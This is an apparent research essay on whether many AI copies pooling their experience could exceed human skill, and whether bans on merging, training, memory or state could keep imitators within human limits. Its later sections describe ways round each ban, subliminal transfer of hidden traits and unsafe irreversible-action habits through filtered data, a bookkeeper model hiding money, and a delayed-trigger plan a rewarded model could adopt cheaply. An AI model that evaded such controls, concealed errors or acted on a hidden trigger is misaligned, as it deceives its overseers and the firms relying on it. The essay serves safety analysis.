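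Hawaii, with 275,000 people, had 71 kinds of tool. Malekula, with 1,100 people, had 13, and its tools were about half as complex. Hawaii therefore had 250 times as many people and roughly five and a half times as many kinds of tool. Judging by these two societies alone, each doubling of the population went with about 24% more kinds. Contact with other islands also seemed to help. Yap, which traded widely, had 43 kinds of tool, while the remote Santa Cruz islands, with almost as many people, had 24.

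Ten societies is a small sample, and population may not be the direct cause. Larger societies tend to have specialists, who improve by practising one craft. Vaesen and colleagues point out that Kline and Boyd didn't separate this effect from the effect of having more people to copy. The distinction matters less for a developer worried about AI, since copies that share only language could benefit from both.

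Other studies give mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues found eight that tested population alongside at least one rival explanation, such as the risk of running out of food, and only two supported a population effect. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* reports a positive result from 40 societies, where population accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% of the variation in the number of tool parts. Henrich and colleagues reply that the negative studies counted only the members of each group, although the theory concerns everyone who shares information, including trading partners. This criticism is fair, but it makes the theory difficult to test where nobody recorded who shared information with whom.

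### Virtual fishing nets and paper planes

Experiments avoid this problem because researchers decide who can see whose work. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes a 2013 experiment in which Maxime Derex and colleagues put 366 male students into groups of two, four, eight or sixteen. A video showed each student how to make a simple arrowhead or a more complicated fishing net. The students then drew their own versions on a computer, which scored each by how much food it would catch. After each of the 15 rounds, they could see their teammates' designs and scores.

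Most students began with worse tools than those in the video. By the end, groups of eight and sixteen had matched or improved on the video's designs. The two largest group sizes did about equally well, so the benefit of adding people may level off quickly, at least for a task this small.

Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had performed worse. They argued that more of the larger groups should have kept the net by chance alone, because they had more players. Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, estimated that a lone player would have a 20% chance of still making nets in the last round. At that rate, 36% of pairs and 97% of groups of sixteen would have at least one member still making nets, and the results were consistent with this. Individual players in larger groups also made nets somewhat more often,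 but the difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore shows that a large group is good at preserving a difficult skill in at least one member, but it is much weaker evidence that each member becomes more skilled. People still have to learn the skill from whoever kept it, whereas a developer could copy an AI that kept it.

Having more teachers can even hinder improvement. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, had 543 students make paper planes, with most of the students arranged in chains of eight generations. Each student in a chain studied the planes of one, two or four predecessors and then built one. Flights became 1.21 metres longer over the eight generations when students had one predecessor, but did not reliably improve when they had two or four, although the larger groups started with better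 planes to copy. Students who saw more planes copied less accurately, possibly because they couldn't keep so many designs in mind.

The difference between the two experiments may be that Derex's students could pick out the best design and ignore the rest, while Fay's had to look at everything. Copies with a shared memory face a similar problem. In tests by Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues, an untrained model did worse on science tasks after reading four records than after reading one. A good search program would help copies more than having more records to read.

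How closely a group's members are connected also matters. In an experiment with people and simple computer players, Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, found that large groups did best when they were only partly connected. Derex and Mesoudi, in *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures*, explain that when people can see everything others do, they tend to settle on the same solution, which leaves fewer different ideas to combine. Very hard skills may be an exception, because learners need repeated contact with people who have mastered them. A rule that only made AI copies share less often could therefore backfire by keeping them different enough to invent more.

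### The burden of knowledge

Modern science retains so much knowledge that newcomers can't absorb it all, whereas small societies may struggle to keep what they know. In the economics paper *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2005, final version 2009), Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. As a field grows, each generation must learn more before it can contribute. People can study for longer, which leaves less of their careers for research, or learn a narrower subject, which forces them to work in teams. Either response makes each researcher less productive alone.

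Jones derived six predictions from this argument and tested them on records of individual inventors. Over time, inventors first patented at older ages, specialised more and worked in larger teams. The data were consistent with all six predictions, and the argument also fits earlier findings that doctorates were getting longer and academics were collaborating more.

Later work has measured the decline in research productivity, but not how much of it the burden causes. Wladawsky-Berger (2018) quotes an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that American research productivity halves every 13 years. At that rate, the same economic growth takes about eight times as much research at the end of a forty-year career as at the start. Longer training could contribute to the decline, but so could a shortage of easy discoveries.

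Some people doubt that the burden of knowledge must keep growing, since new theories can replace old ones. In the LessWrong discussion *against the burden of knowledge*, a reader replies that physicists still study Newton after Einstein, and that anyone proposing a better theory must master the current one to explain what is wrong with it. That seems right for researchers at the frontier, although good textbooks can help them get there faster.

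Even copies that never merge would escape much of this burden. A thousand people who each train for ten years spend 10,000 years in total. A developer trains a model once, and all thousand copies start with whatever it learned from the published literature. Without pooling, the copies would have to learn from one another as people do, but only what they discovered after that training.

### Past any person is not past humanity

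Groups of people already do things that no individual could do alone. In Derex and Boyd's experiment, groups made virtual objects more complex than anyone could have made alone in the same time. Ridley notes that no single person knows how to make most modern technologies from scratch. An international accounting firm can handle the tax law of a hundred countries, although none of its partners could do so alone.

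Surpassing any single human is a much lower bar than surpassing humanity. A thousand bookkeeping copies that only sent one another messages could surpass any single human the way an accounting firm does, by dividing up the subject and asking whoever knows. To surpass humanity, they would have to do something that firms, universities and professions can't do with all their members and records. AI has contributed to at least one such result, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude in November 2026.

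The makers of an imitation-bounded design need to say whether their threshold applies to each copy or to the group. Capping each copy at human level doesn't cap what a thousand copies can do together, and neither would a ban on merging their weights. At most, such a ban might keep the group closer to a human organisation. People have long supervised organisations through auditors, regulators and courts, but they do it less reliably than they supervise one colleague, and a large firm can hide a fraud for years.

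### What copies avoid, and what they still face

A group of copies would still have large advantages over a group of people with the same skills. When an experienced bookkeeper retires, her firm has to train a replacement and loses anything she never explained. An experienced copy can be duplicated with everything it has learned, even if merging copies is banned. The group would therefore avoid the losses that, in Henrich's account, make small groups forget skills.

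Without merging, copies would still have to put their skills into words. This would probably be easier for them than for people, because the writer and reader start with the same vocabulary and background knowledge, but the writer could still leave out an important step.

Neither duplication nor merging removes the need to coordinate. Fay and colleagues cite research showing that each person produces fewer ideas as a brainstorming group grows. If each of a thousand copies read one page from every other copy each day, it would have 999 pages to read before starting work. A central store shortens the reading, but someone still has to decide which records are worth reading and what each copy should do.

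Copies may also be worse than people at noticing their own mistakes, because they start with the same errors and frequent sharing makes them more alike. A human firm gets some variety without trying, because it hires people who trained in different places and have made different mistakes. Developers would have to create that variety deliberately, for example by giving copies different work or using several unrelated models.

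No form of sharing makes the outside world respond sooner. An islander trying a new kind of net had to wait to see how many fish it caught. AI copies that chase late payments can try many different letters at once, but they still have to wait to see whether the money arrives.

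## How fast pooling could work: estimates, a worked model and the limits

Nobody has measured how long AI copies that pool their experience would take to overtake an experienced worker. A simple calculation gives a rough estimate and shows which assumptions matter most.

### A career's experience in days

A forty-year career contains about 80,000 working hours. Ten thousand copies working day and night collect 240,000 hours between them every day, or three careers' worth. If a model learned as much from an hour of work as a person does, the copies would have a career's learning after eight hours.

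Today's models usually learn much less. Let *k* be the number of hours a model needs to learn what a person learns in one. With *n* copies, the time it takes to acquire one career's worth of learning is

*t* = 80,000*k* / 24*n* ≈ 3,333*k* / *n* days.

If *k* is 1,000, ten thousand copies need about 333 days, which is still more than forty times as fast as a person. Changing either *k* or the number of copies changes this estimate enormously.

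| Hours needed per human hour (*k*) | 1,000 copies | 10,000 copies | 1,000,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 days | 8 hours | 5 minutes |
| 100 | 333 days | 33 days | 8 hours |
| 1,000 | 9 years | 333 days | 3.3 days |
| 1,000,000 | 9,100 years | 910 years | 9 years |

The formula overstates how much the copies gain from pooling. It assumes that they always have work, but a small firm's bookkeeper doesn't have enough invoices to fill a 24-hour day. It also assumes that no two copies learn the same lesson and that merging loses nothing.

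On the other hand, copies may work faster than people. In his 2023 forecast, *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, Jacob Steinhardt estimated that a model in 2030 would process words about five times as fast as a person. That would divide every time in the table by five wherever there was enough to do. Steinhardt also estimated that the model's copies could do 2,500 human-equivalent years of learning in a day. About 900,000 copies would collect that much experience in a day at human speed, so his estimate amounts to setting *k* at 1.

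### How much more experience a model needs

The largest estimates of *k* come from comparing how much language people and models take in. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay from June 2026, Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, roughly 50,000 to a million times as many. Earlier figures were lower. Frank (2023) found a gap of three to five orders of magnitude, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) puts it at three to four for a child of thirteen. Patel doesn't think bigger models will close the gap, because he calculates from published scaling laws that even infinitely many parameters would cut the data needed only about tenfold.

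These ratios probably exaggerate the problem for a copy learning a job, because the training text taught the model law, chemistry and dozens of languages, which no child learns. For pooling, the relevant ratio is how much more experience a trained model needs than a person to learn one more skill. Patel argues that it still needs much more, because a student may try a textbook problem once or twice while a model in training makes hundreds or thousands of attempts. That would put *k* at roughly 100 to 1,000.

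The LessWrong post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. AlphaStar needed about 13,300 years of self-play, but it began without the years of seeing, moving and reasoning that a person brings to a first game of StarCraft. A teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours has had almost two decades of preparation. The post gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing program could learn from about two years of varied driving to drive as well as a person.

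Steven Byrnes objected in the comments that no known algorithm could spend eighteen years exploring virtual worlds, reading and watching videos, and then learn to drive in thirty hours. He also pointed out that people born deaf and blind are just as intelligent as anyone else, so seeing and hearing a great deal can't be what makes people learn quickly. The fairer comparison lowers *k*, but Byrnes gives good reasons to think it is still well above 1 for a skill like driving.

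Two experiments gave people and trained models the same unfamiliar material, with very different results. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used 20 invented text games with hidden rules. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Players had five rounds of most games and ten of the hardest. Claude Opus 5.5 reached an average peak score of 80.1, against 84.3 for the top-ranked human play, but its average over all rounds was higher (61.0 against 53.5). It improved by 23.0 points between the early and late rounds, compared with 21.6, so *k* is close to 1 for this kind of learning.

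In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, Han and McClelland instead fine-tuned the models on new material. People learned the material and applied it to new examples, but the models largely failed to.

The difference probably arises because the game players stored what they learned as text records of earlier rounds, and their weights never changed. A bookkeeping copy may therefore need only one encounter to learn a rule it can write down, but thousands of examples to learn to spot suspicious invoices. The games also lasted only a few rounds, so they are closer to someone's first week in a job than to decades of experience.

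### Diminishing returns from more copies

In the formula, the thousandth career of experience counts as much as the first. Patel doubts this in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, where he imagines copies of a model working as consultants. He thinks each of the first thousand copies would learn a great deal, and each of the next thousand less. He doubts that the millionth would see anything very important that the other 999,999 had missed, and suggests that improvement might follow a power law in the number of copies.

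He gives no exponent, so the −0.1 used here is only an illustration. If the error rate is proportional to *E*^(−0.1), where *E* is the amount learned, measured in careers, a thousand careers of learning only halve the error rate, because 1,000^(−0.1) ≈ 0.5. Halving it again takes a million careers in total.

If *k* is 1,000, ten thousand copies would match a forty-year veteran after 333 days. They would need 2.9 careers of learning, or about two years and seven months from the start, to make 10% fewer mistakes than the veteran, and more than 900 years to make half as many. The copies would therefore pass the individual human limit fairly soon but then improve very slowly.

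The forecast depends heavily on the exponent. With an exponent of −0.5 instead of −0.1, the copies would make 10% fewer mistakes than the veteran after about 14 months and half as many after less than four years.

One reply to Patel is that some work has a long tail of rare cases. In research, for example, even the billionth copy might come across something that no other copy had seen. The length of the tail can also explain where a power law might come from. Let the chance of meeting the *r*th most common kind of case be proportional to *r*^(−*a*), where *a* is greater than 1. After *E* cases, the copies will have met most kinds that turn up more often than once in *E* cases, which are roughly the first *E*^(1/*a*) kinds. The chance that the next case is of an unfamiliar kind is then proportional to

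*E*^(−(*a* − 1)/*a*).

If *a* is 2, rare cases make up little of the work. The exponent is −0.5, and a thousand times more experience removes about 97% of the surprises. If *a* is 1.11, rare cases make up much more of the work. The exponent is about −0.1, and the same increase in experience removes only half of the surprises.

So Patel's doubt and the reply can both be correct, but for different jobs. If a job has a short tail of rare cases, earlier copies will have met nearly all of them, and the millionth copy will see nothing new. The millionth copy does see something new in a job with a long tail, but so many other rare cases remain that the model is only slightly better prepared for the next one.

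Extra copies keep their full value for learning one particular rare case. A thousand copies would need a century to see 5,000 examples of the tax-fraud scheme, but ten thousand would need ten years and a million about five weeks, provided there are enough firms and enough fraud for that many copies.

Copies doing the same thing at the same time run out of new things to teach much sooner. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) reports training a small model on attempts recorded in the last step of a successful training run. With 16 attempts, the model's accuracy on a mathematics test was 3.3 percentage points lower than with all 4,096. With 1,024 the gap was 0.7 points, and with 2,048 it closed. On a second test, 64 attempts worked about as well as all 4,096.

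### How many copies can learn at once

Training also limits how many copies can usefully contribute to one update of the weights. An update based on a few records depends heavily on which records happen to be included, but one based on millions already points in almost exactly the right direction, so doubling the number of records hardly changes it.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out where the benefit runs out. Let *G* be the true gradient of the error, Σ the variation between the gradients of single records, and *H* the way the gradient changes as the weights move. Averaging *B* records divides the variation by *B*. If training then moves the weights against this averaged gradient with step size ε, the error falls on average by approximately

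ε|*G*|² − ½ε²[*G*ᵀ*HG* + tr(*H*Σ)/*B*].

The first term is the progress from moving in the right direction. The second is the loss from overshooting, which is greater when the estimate is noisy. With the best choice of ε, the improvement is

Δ*L* = Δ*L*_max / (1 + *B*_noise/*B*), where *B*_noise = tr(*H*Σ) / *G*ᵀ*HG*.

*B*_noise is the gradient noise scale. Since each update makes only this fraction of the greatest possible progress, the number of updates needed to reach a given level is

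*S* = *S*_min(1 + *B*_noise/*B*).

*S*_min is the number needed with unlimited records. When *B* equals *B*_noise, training takes twice that many.

In the next table, each copy contributes one record per update and *S*_min is 1,000.

| Copies | Updates if *B*_noise is 1,000 | Updates if *B*_noise is 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,001,000 | 10 billion |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 10 million |
| 1,001,000 | 1,001 | 11,000 |

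With a noise scale of 1,000, the first thousand copies save 999,000 updates, and the next million save 999. With a noise scale of 10 million, the first thousand copies still save about a thousand times as many updates as the next million do. But the extra million are well worth adding, because they make training about 900 times as fast.

Each column is realistic for some task. McCandlish and his co-authors found useful limits ranging from 20 images for a simple image model to more than 10 million observations for the full version of Dota 2. They expected higher limits for harder tasks and for tasks with rare or delayed rewards. The limit typically grew at least tenfold during training.

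Newer measurements support the general pattern but not the use of the noise scale to predict the limit. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the limit directly by restarting the training of two language models at various points with different batch sizes. The limit began near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents per update. Estimates based on the noise scale were several orders of magnitude too low.

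In reinforcement learning, the noise scale can instead overestimate the useful batch size. Li, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Two Clocks*, trained a small model on mathematics, making eight updates from each batch of responses. They found a limit of about 2,000 to 9,000 responses per batch, or roughly 240 to 1,200 per update, well below the noise scale. The limit fell when they raised the learning rate. Without a common safeguard that limits each update, training collapsed after about 30,000 to 50,000 responses with batches of either 512 or 4,096. The larger batches therefore allowed only 56 to 80 updates before collapse, compared with 648 for the smaller ones.

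Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, made only one update from each batch and found that the useful batch size was limited to roughly 8,000 responses for a model of 30 billion parameters. Raising the batch from 512 responses to 8,192 cut the updates needed from 200 to 15. Doubling it to 16,384 cut them only to 12 and required 60% more responses in total. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that performance levelled off at a batch size of 2,048.

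For a single kind of task, then, ten thousand copies that each contribute one attempt are near or beyond the useful maximum. The limit should be higher when copies do different jobs, because their records vary more and each job has its own lessons. This is another reason to expect pooling to produce breadth more easily than depth.

More experience also raises the limit but doesn't remove it. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula from earlier experiments that sets the largest useful batch at 22.91 × *D*^0.47, where *D* is the total number of training tokens. Training on a thousand times as much text increases the largest useful batch about 26-fold, so it still takes about 39 times as many sequential updates, even with unlimited copies.

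This limit wouldn't matter much if the developer already had the records, because a computer can make thousands of updates in a few days and process stored records in batches of any size. The limit becomes serious when each update has to wait for the copies to try something new and see the result.

### Recording a thousand workers

A developer could also skip much of this practice by recording people. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, published by the research group Forethought in September 2026, estimates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience, or roughly eight careers. An AI that learned as well as a person could learn from all of it, but an AI with a *k* of 1,000 would learn only about as much as one new employee does in four months.

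Forethought's four-month estimate therefore depends on better learning algorithms arriving first and doesn't apply to today's models. It assumes that AI has already automated AI research and made rapid progress inside data centres, ending with algorithms that need no more experience than people do to learn. Forethought expects these algorithms to work outside the data centre because learning methods transfer well even when trained networks don't. For example, the AlphaZero algorithm learned both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go.

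Records also become harder to improve once a model reaches the level of the best individual people, which is the limit the copies are trying to pass. Developers can pay experts to demonstrate good work only up to that level. After that, the AI has to create better examples itself, by thinking for longer or by practising on problems whose answers it can check. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not stop it, and would be surprised if data bottlenecks made the burst of AI research take more than twice as long.

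A related problem is that new discoveries come with few examples to train on. Today's models understand the Transformer, the design they are built on, because people have written millions of explanations and programs that use it. Training on a few write-ups of a technique that an AI has just invented would teach a model much less, so the developer would first have to generate many varied examples. A breakthrough by one copy could be in every other copy's notes within minutes, but turning it into a skill in their weights could take much longer.

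Firms may also refuse to share their records for fear of helping competitors. Forethought thinks an AI company could overcome this by paying a firm more than it expected to earn from its secrets, perhaps in the AI company's shares. Otherwise, the AI company could train a version of the model that only that firm may use. That would automate the firm's work without pooling its experience with anyone else's, and Forethought accepts that learning would be slower. It still guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the burst of AI research.

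### Results that take years

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that even a perfect learning algorithm can't learn from experience that nobody has recorded. Much has been written about negotiation, for example, but there is almost no step-by-step record of how anyone persuaded an armed group. He doubts that simulations can fill the gap, because people often reveal what they want only when someone makes them a real offer. He therefore expects AI to learn most skills by doing real work across the economy, slowly and at considerable expense.

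Forethought's thousand recorded workers are a partial answer, since they would create the missing records for ordinary jobs. They wouldn't help much with Reed's point about time. If each result takes a time τ to arrive, and a model needs *S* updates that each build on the last, learning takes at least

*t* = *S* × τ,

however many copies take part. The mathematics model in Li, Wang and colleagues' experiment needed 15 updates with 8,192 responses each, and six with the largest batch they tried. The next table applies those two numbers to slower work, which could well need more.

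| Work | Time to a result | Six updates | Fifteen updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching accounts to a bank statement | 1 day | 6 days | 15 days |
| Chasing late payments | 2 months | 1 year | 2.5 years |
| Testing a drug's long-term effects | 10 years | 60 years | 150 years |

Cursor can retrain its coding model every five hours because programmers react to an edit almost at once. A company that tests drugs can't do this, even with a million copies that think a hundred times as fast as people. It could look for earlier signs that a drug is working, such as changes in the blood, but would have to establish that those signs predict what happens ten years later.

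A reader commenting on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that a large group of AI copies would learn most jobs faster than people do, even if it needed a thousand times as much data as a person, because tens of thousands of copies would be collecting it. The 333-day calculation also suggests this. The reader makes an exception for learning to win wars, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars.

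Slow results hold people back too. A medical researcher can see at most four ten-year trials through in a forty-year career, one after another. If copies followed 500 such trials at the same time, they would also wait ten years for the first result, but they would then know all 500 outcomes. That advantage depends on there being 500 separate trials, because a thousand copies that all watched the same war would still see only one outcome.

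## Would forbidding pooling keep imitators within human limits?

In trades where results come back quickly, copies that pool their experience might surpass a forty-year veteran within a year or so. A developer who wants its imitators to stay within human limits could promise not to pool what they learn. How useful that promise is depends on what it forbids and which safety argument it has to support.

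### Two reasons to stay close to people

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator very probably wouldn't cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with that control would let everyone die. An AI that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and training pushes an imitator towards behaviour that nobody can tell apart from a person's. They conclude that regulators can treat imitators differently from AI that plans for long-term goals.

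Cohen and Hutter also answer six objections, most of which suppose that a goal-seeking part could form inside the imitator and take it over. One objection is that predicting people well may require a part that decides what to pay attention to, and that this part might seek power over the world to make its predictions more accurate. They reply that such a part would only have seen its choices affect the calculation it belongs to, so it would have no reason to think they affected anything else. Another objection is that an imitator able to simulate human planning must contain a planner. They answer that working out a plan inside a simulation doesn't carry it out. They are less confident about a reply that depends on how the network is built.

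The article doesn't discuss many copies acting together, and it assumes that training ends before release. Its argument partly carries over to groups, because no organisation has ever controlled all of humanity. But no organisation has had a million members who think alike and never sleep. Learning after release is a bigger problem. A model that trains on its own copies' records is imitating its previous version instead of people, and the argument gives no reason to expect it to stay human-like after many rounds. Broad knowledge is less of a threat, since an imitator that knew the tax law of a hundred countries could still behave like an ordinary, decent bookkeeper.

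The AI company Conjecture wanted a limit on ability itself. In 2023 it proposed cognitive emulation, which meant building systems "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Engineers would assemble each system from parts they understand, rather than train a single large network on human behaviour, and would keep track of any parts they don't understand. The aim was to predict what the system can do and keep it within the human range, which existing laws and institutions can handle. As a test, Conjecture proposes that in any scheme that relies on people, the developer should be able to replace the people with emulations without drastically changing how the scheme behaves.

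Conjecture doesn't discuss many copies or learning after release either, but its test applies to both. One emulation could replace the bookkeeper at the building-supplies firm and pass. If emulations replaced the bookkeepers at all thousand firms and merged their weights every night, the scheme would fail the test, because no thousand people can do that. Conjecture adds in a footnote that it doesn't claim human minds would stay safe through 100,000 years of self-improvement. A million copies would together accumulate 100,000 years of experience in about five weeks, though experience isn't the same as self-improvement.

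A reader of the proposal objected that people don't know how to make even human organisations safe, citing companies racing to build AI. This is a fair point about groups of emulations, whether or not they pool experience.

### Four bans on a thousand bookkeepers

A promise not to pool could mean several things. Here are four versions, each of which includes the ones before it:

1. Under a merging ban, the developer may not combine the weights of copies that trained separately.
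2. Under a training ban, the developer also may not train any model on records of the copies' work for customers.
3. Under a memory ban, copies also may not read a store that other copies write to.
4. Under a reset rule, each copy also returns to its released state after every task, without any notes.

The merging ban would barely hinder the bookkeepers' developer, which could instead collect the records of all thousand firms and fine-tune one model on them. This often works about as well as merging and may keep more of the rare lessons. It would be ruled out only for firms that refuse to let their records leave the building. The ban is also hard to draft. A broad rule would outlaw the lock-step averaging that developers use to train every large model, while a rule with an exception for it would let pooled training continue.

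A merging ban also lets each copy keep learning from its own work. One copy working day and night at five times human speed would work a full career's hours in under two years. If it learned as much per hour as a person and had enough to do, it would pass the individual human limit on its own. The developer could then install duplicates of that copy at every firm without merging anything.

The training ban stops that, because no copy's weights change after release. But the lesson about the doubled refunds still spreads, because the first copy writes it in the shared store and the other fifty-nine read it the same day.

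A ban on shared memory would leave each copy with only a private notebook. But the developer could save the most experienced copy, notebook included, and install it at the other firms every month. Copies could also tell one another what they've learned. The building-supplies firm's copy writes to suppliers, some of whose bookkeepers are also copies, and it could mention the refunds in an email or post the fix on a public forum. If a thousand copies can search an archive of their emails, the archive works as a shared memory. But forbidding copies to write to one another at all would stop them from doing much of their job.

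The reset rule removes the notebook, but in April the first copy could still learn of the fault from a comment beside March's deleted refunds or from a script left in the firm's folder. Human bookkeepers leave such traces for their successors, and an auditor would object if they didn't. The rule also needs a time limit, since a developer could otherwise define a "task" as running a firm's accounts for ten years.

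None of the four bans affects what the model had learned before its release. Its first stage of training had already pooled the writing of millions of people, and a model that imitates many people can sometimes outscore each of them.

### Outputs that train the next model

Whatever the copies write in public can also end up in the next model's training data. If copies post the refund fix on enough forums, a model trained on next year's web pages will be able to apply it from the start. A strict training ban would have to cover this text too. The developer could try to filter out the copies' discoveries, but there is some evidence that filtering by content misses things.

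In 2025 researchers discovered that a model can pass on a trait through data unrelated to that trait, an effect called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a "student" from the same base model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often says owl.

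Skills can also pass between models this way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher model to count letters and had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions. Training on those answers raised a student model's counting accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%. Accuracy reached 59.8% when the researchers confined the training of both models to one type of layer, which developers don't normally do. A student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions didn't improve.

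An entirely new skill was harder to pass on. The researchers trained a teacher model to predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network, which no model could have read about. Its student's predictions accounted for 38% of the variation in those outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's and 27% for a simple linear formula. But this student had learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 likeliest next tokens. A student that saw only the teacher's words learned only the format of the answers. Published text contains only the words, so the hidden route seems much better at strengthening half-formed abilities than at transmitting discoveries. More data might change that, since a habit of answering in French when a prompt contained a woman's name did pass through words alone once the researchers used 50 times as much text.

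Every student fell short of its teacher, so this route is unlikely to carry copies past the best of them. The greater worry is that it could spread bad habits. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, gave a teacher agent a tendency to choose irreversible actions, collected its records of harmless tasks and removed any that showed the tendency. On ambiguous tasks, students trained on the remaining records chose an irreversible action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The three training runs ranged from 8.8% to 59.8%, and some of the increase came from the style of the records, since students of a harmless teacher also reached 6.9%. If the bookkeeping copies had learned to hide unexplained differences under "miscellaneous expenses", even their honest records might pass on the habit, though nobody has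 tested anything like that.

Careful wording doesn't solve the problem either. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that a preference passed through faithful paraphrases of other text, and that the effect was about as strong when the text contradicted the preference.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trace it to low-rank adapters, small add-ons that developers often train in place of the full weights. Their student models lost the trait under full fine-tuning, and often when the opening instructions changed. One student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when given the instructions used in its training, but in 13.0% without any instructions. The original model's rate was 8.9%.

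Feng and colleagues also found little transfer under full fine-tuning on about 26,000 number lists. The student named cats 3% of the time, compared with 87% with the smallest adapter. But transfer grew with the number of different examples, and full fine-tuning could also produce it with far more data. Transfer is therefore hard to dismiss for a thousand bookkeepers, who would write millions of records.

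The best protection seems to be a different starting point. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a student from another company's base model on the letter-counter's answers, the student scored 9.5%, about the same as its comparison model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find some transfer between different models, but it was much weaker than between copies of the same model. Among students whose preference rose above that of every comparison model, the median increase was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and 0.8 points when they differed in both their random starting weights and the order of their training data. A developer that fine-tunes its next version from the same base therefore runs a much greater risk than one that starts afresh. Starting afresh doesn't protect against the forum post, though, because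 any model can read it.

### Depth, breadth and delay

| Ban | Breadth gained after release | Depth gained after release |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | Almost unaffected | Almost unaffected |
| Training | Continues through shared notes | Limited for skills that are hard to write down |
| Memory | Slower, through messages and duplicated notebooks | Limited to what one copy's notes can hold |
| Reset | Close to nothing until the next model | Close to nothing until the next model |

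The merging ban at most slows the copies down. The training ban limits depth the most, because an ability such as noticing that an invoice looks wrong probably has to be in the weights. It also prevents copies from turning fifty rare fraud cases into a trained skill, although they could still read about all fifty. The memory ban mainly limits breadth, since a copy that has worked only for a dentist can no longer look up what the shipping agent's copy learned. The copies could still cover every trade together by asking one another.

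Only the reset rule comes close to keeping a copy at the level it had at release. That keeps the copy within human limits only if the released model was within them, and today's models can recall a wider range of material than any human can.

The released model could exceed human limits in depth too, because none of the bans covers practice before release. The developer could have thousands of copies practise on invented ledgers for reward, as developers do with reasoning models. So a ban on pooling customers' records can't limit depth unless the developer also stops rewarding results.

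### Tying a rewarded model to an imitator

Many developers try to get some of the benefits of reward while keeping the model close to human behaviour. They start with an imitator and train it with rewards, subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows as the model's behaviour moves away from the imitator's. The penalty is a KL divergence, the same measure of difference that appears in the proof about unfiltered records.

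If π₀(*x*) is the imitator's probability of producing *x*, and *r*(*x*) is the reward measured in units of the penalty, the best possible result of this training is

π(*x*) = π₀(*x*) exp(*r*(*x*)) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives this and compares it to updating a prior belief on evidence. The imitator supplies the prior and the reward acts as the evidence.

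Suppose an imitator of honest bookkeepers would hide the unexplained $43 one time in a thousand. If hiding it earns 7 more units of reward than admitting it, training multiplies the odds of hiding it by e⁷, or about 1,100, and the trained model hides the money slightly more than half the time. The penalty completely prevents only actions that the imitator gives a probability of exactly zero, because no reward can raise that probability.

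An imitator that learned from examples can rarely be that certain. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) prove that this uncertainty becomes a serious weakness in new situations. They prove this for an ideal imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of how people behave and gives shorter programs more weight.

Suppose that under one hypothesis bookkeepers act normally, and under a second they act normally until 2030 and then do whatever earns the most reward. Every record up to the end of 2029 fits both equally well. The second hypothesis needs a longer program, but the extra length Δ only has to cover the date, the reward, one number used in the calculation and a short search for good actions. Its weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first. A rewarded model can adopt the second hypothesis as its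 plan for a one-time penalty of at most about Δ bits, which covers its whole lifetime. If Δ were 30, the imitator might assign the plan a probability a billion times lower than that of normal behaviour, and the penalty would still be only 30 bits.

More human data hardly helps. It rules out any plan whose trigger has already occurred, but simple, unprecedented events keep happening. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. Copies of an AI would probably encounter more such events than people do, since much about their situation would be new.

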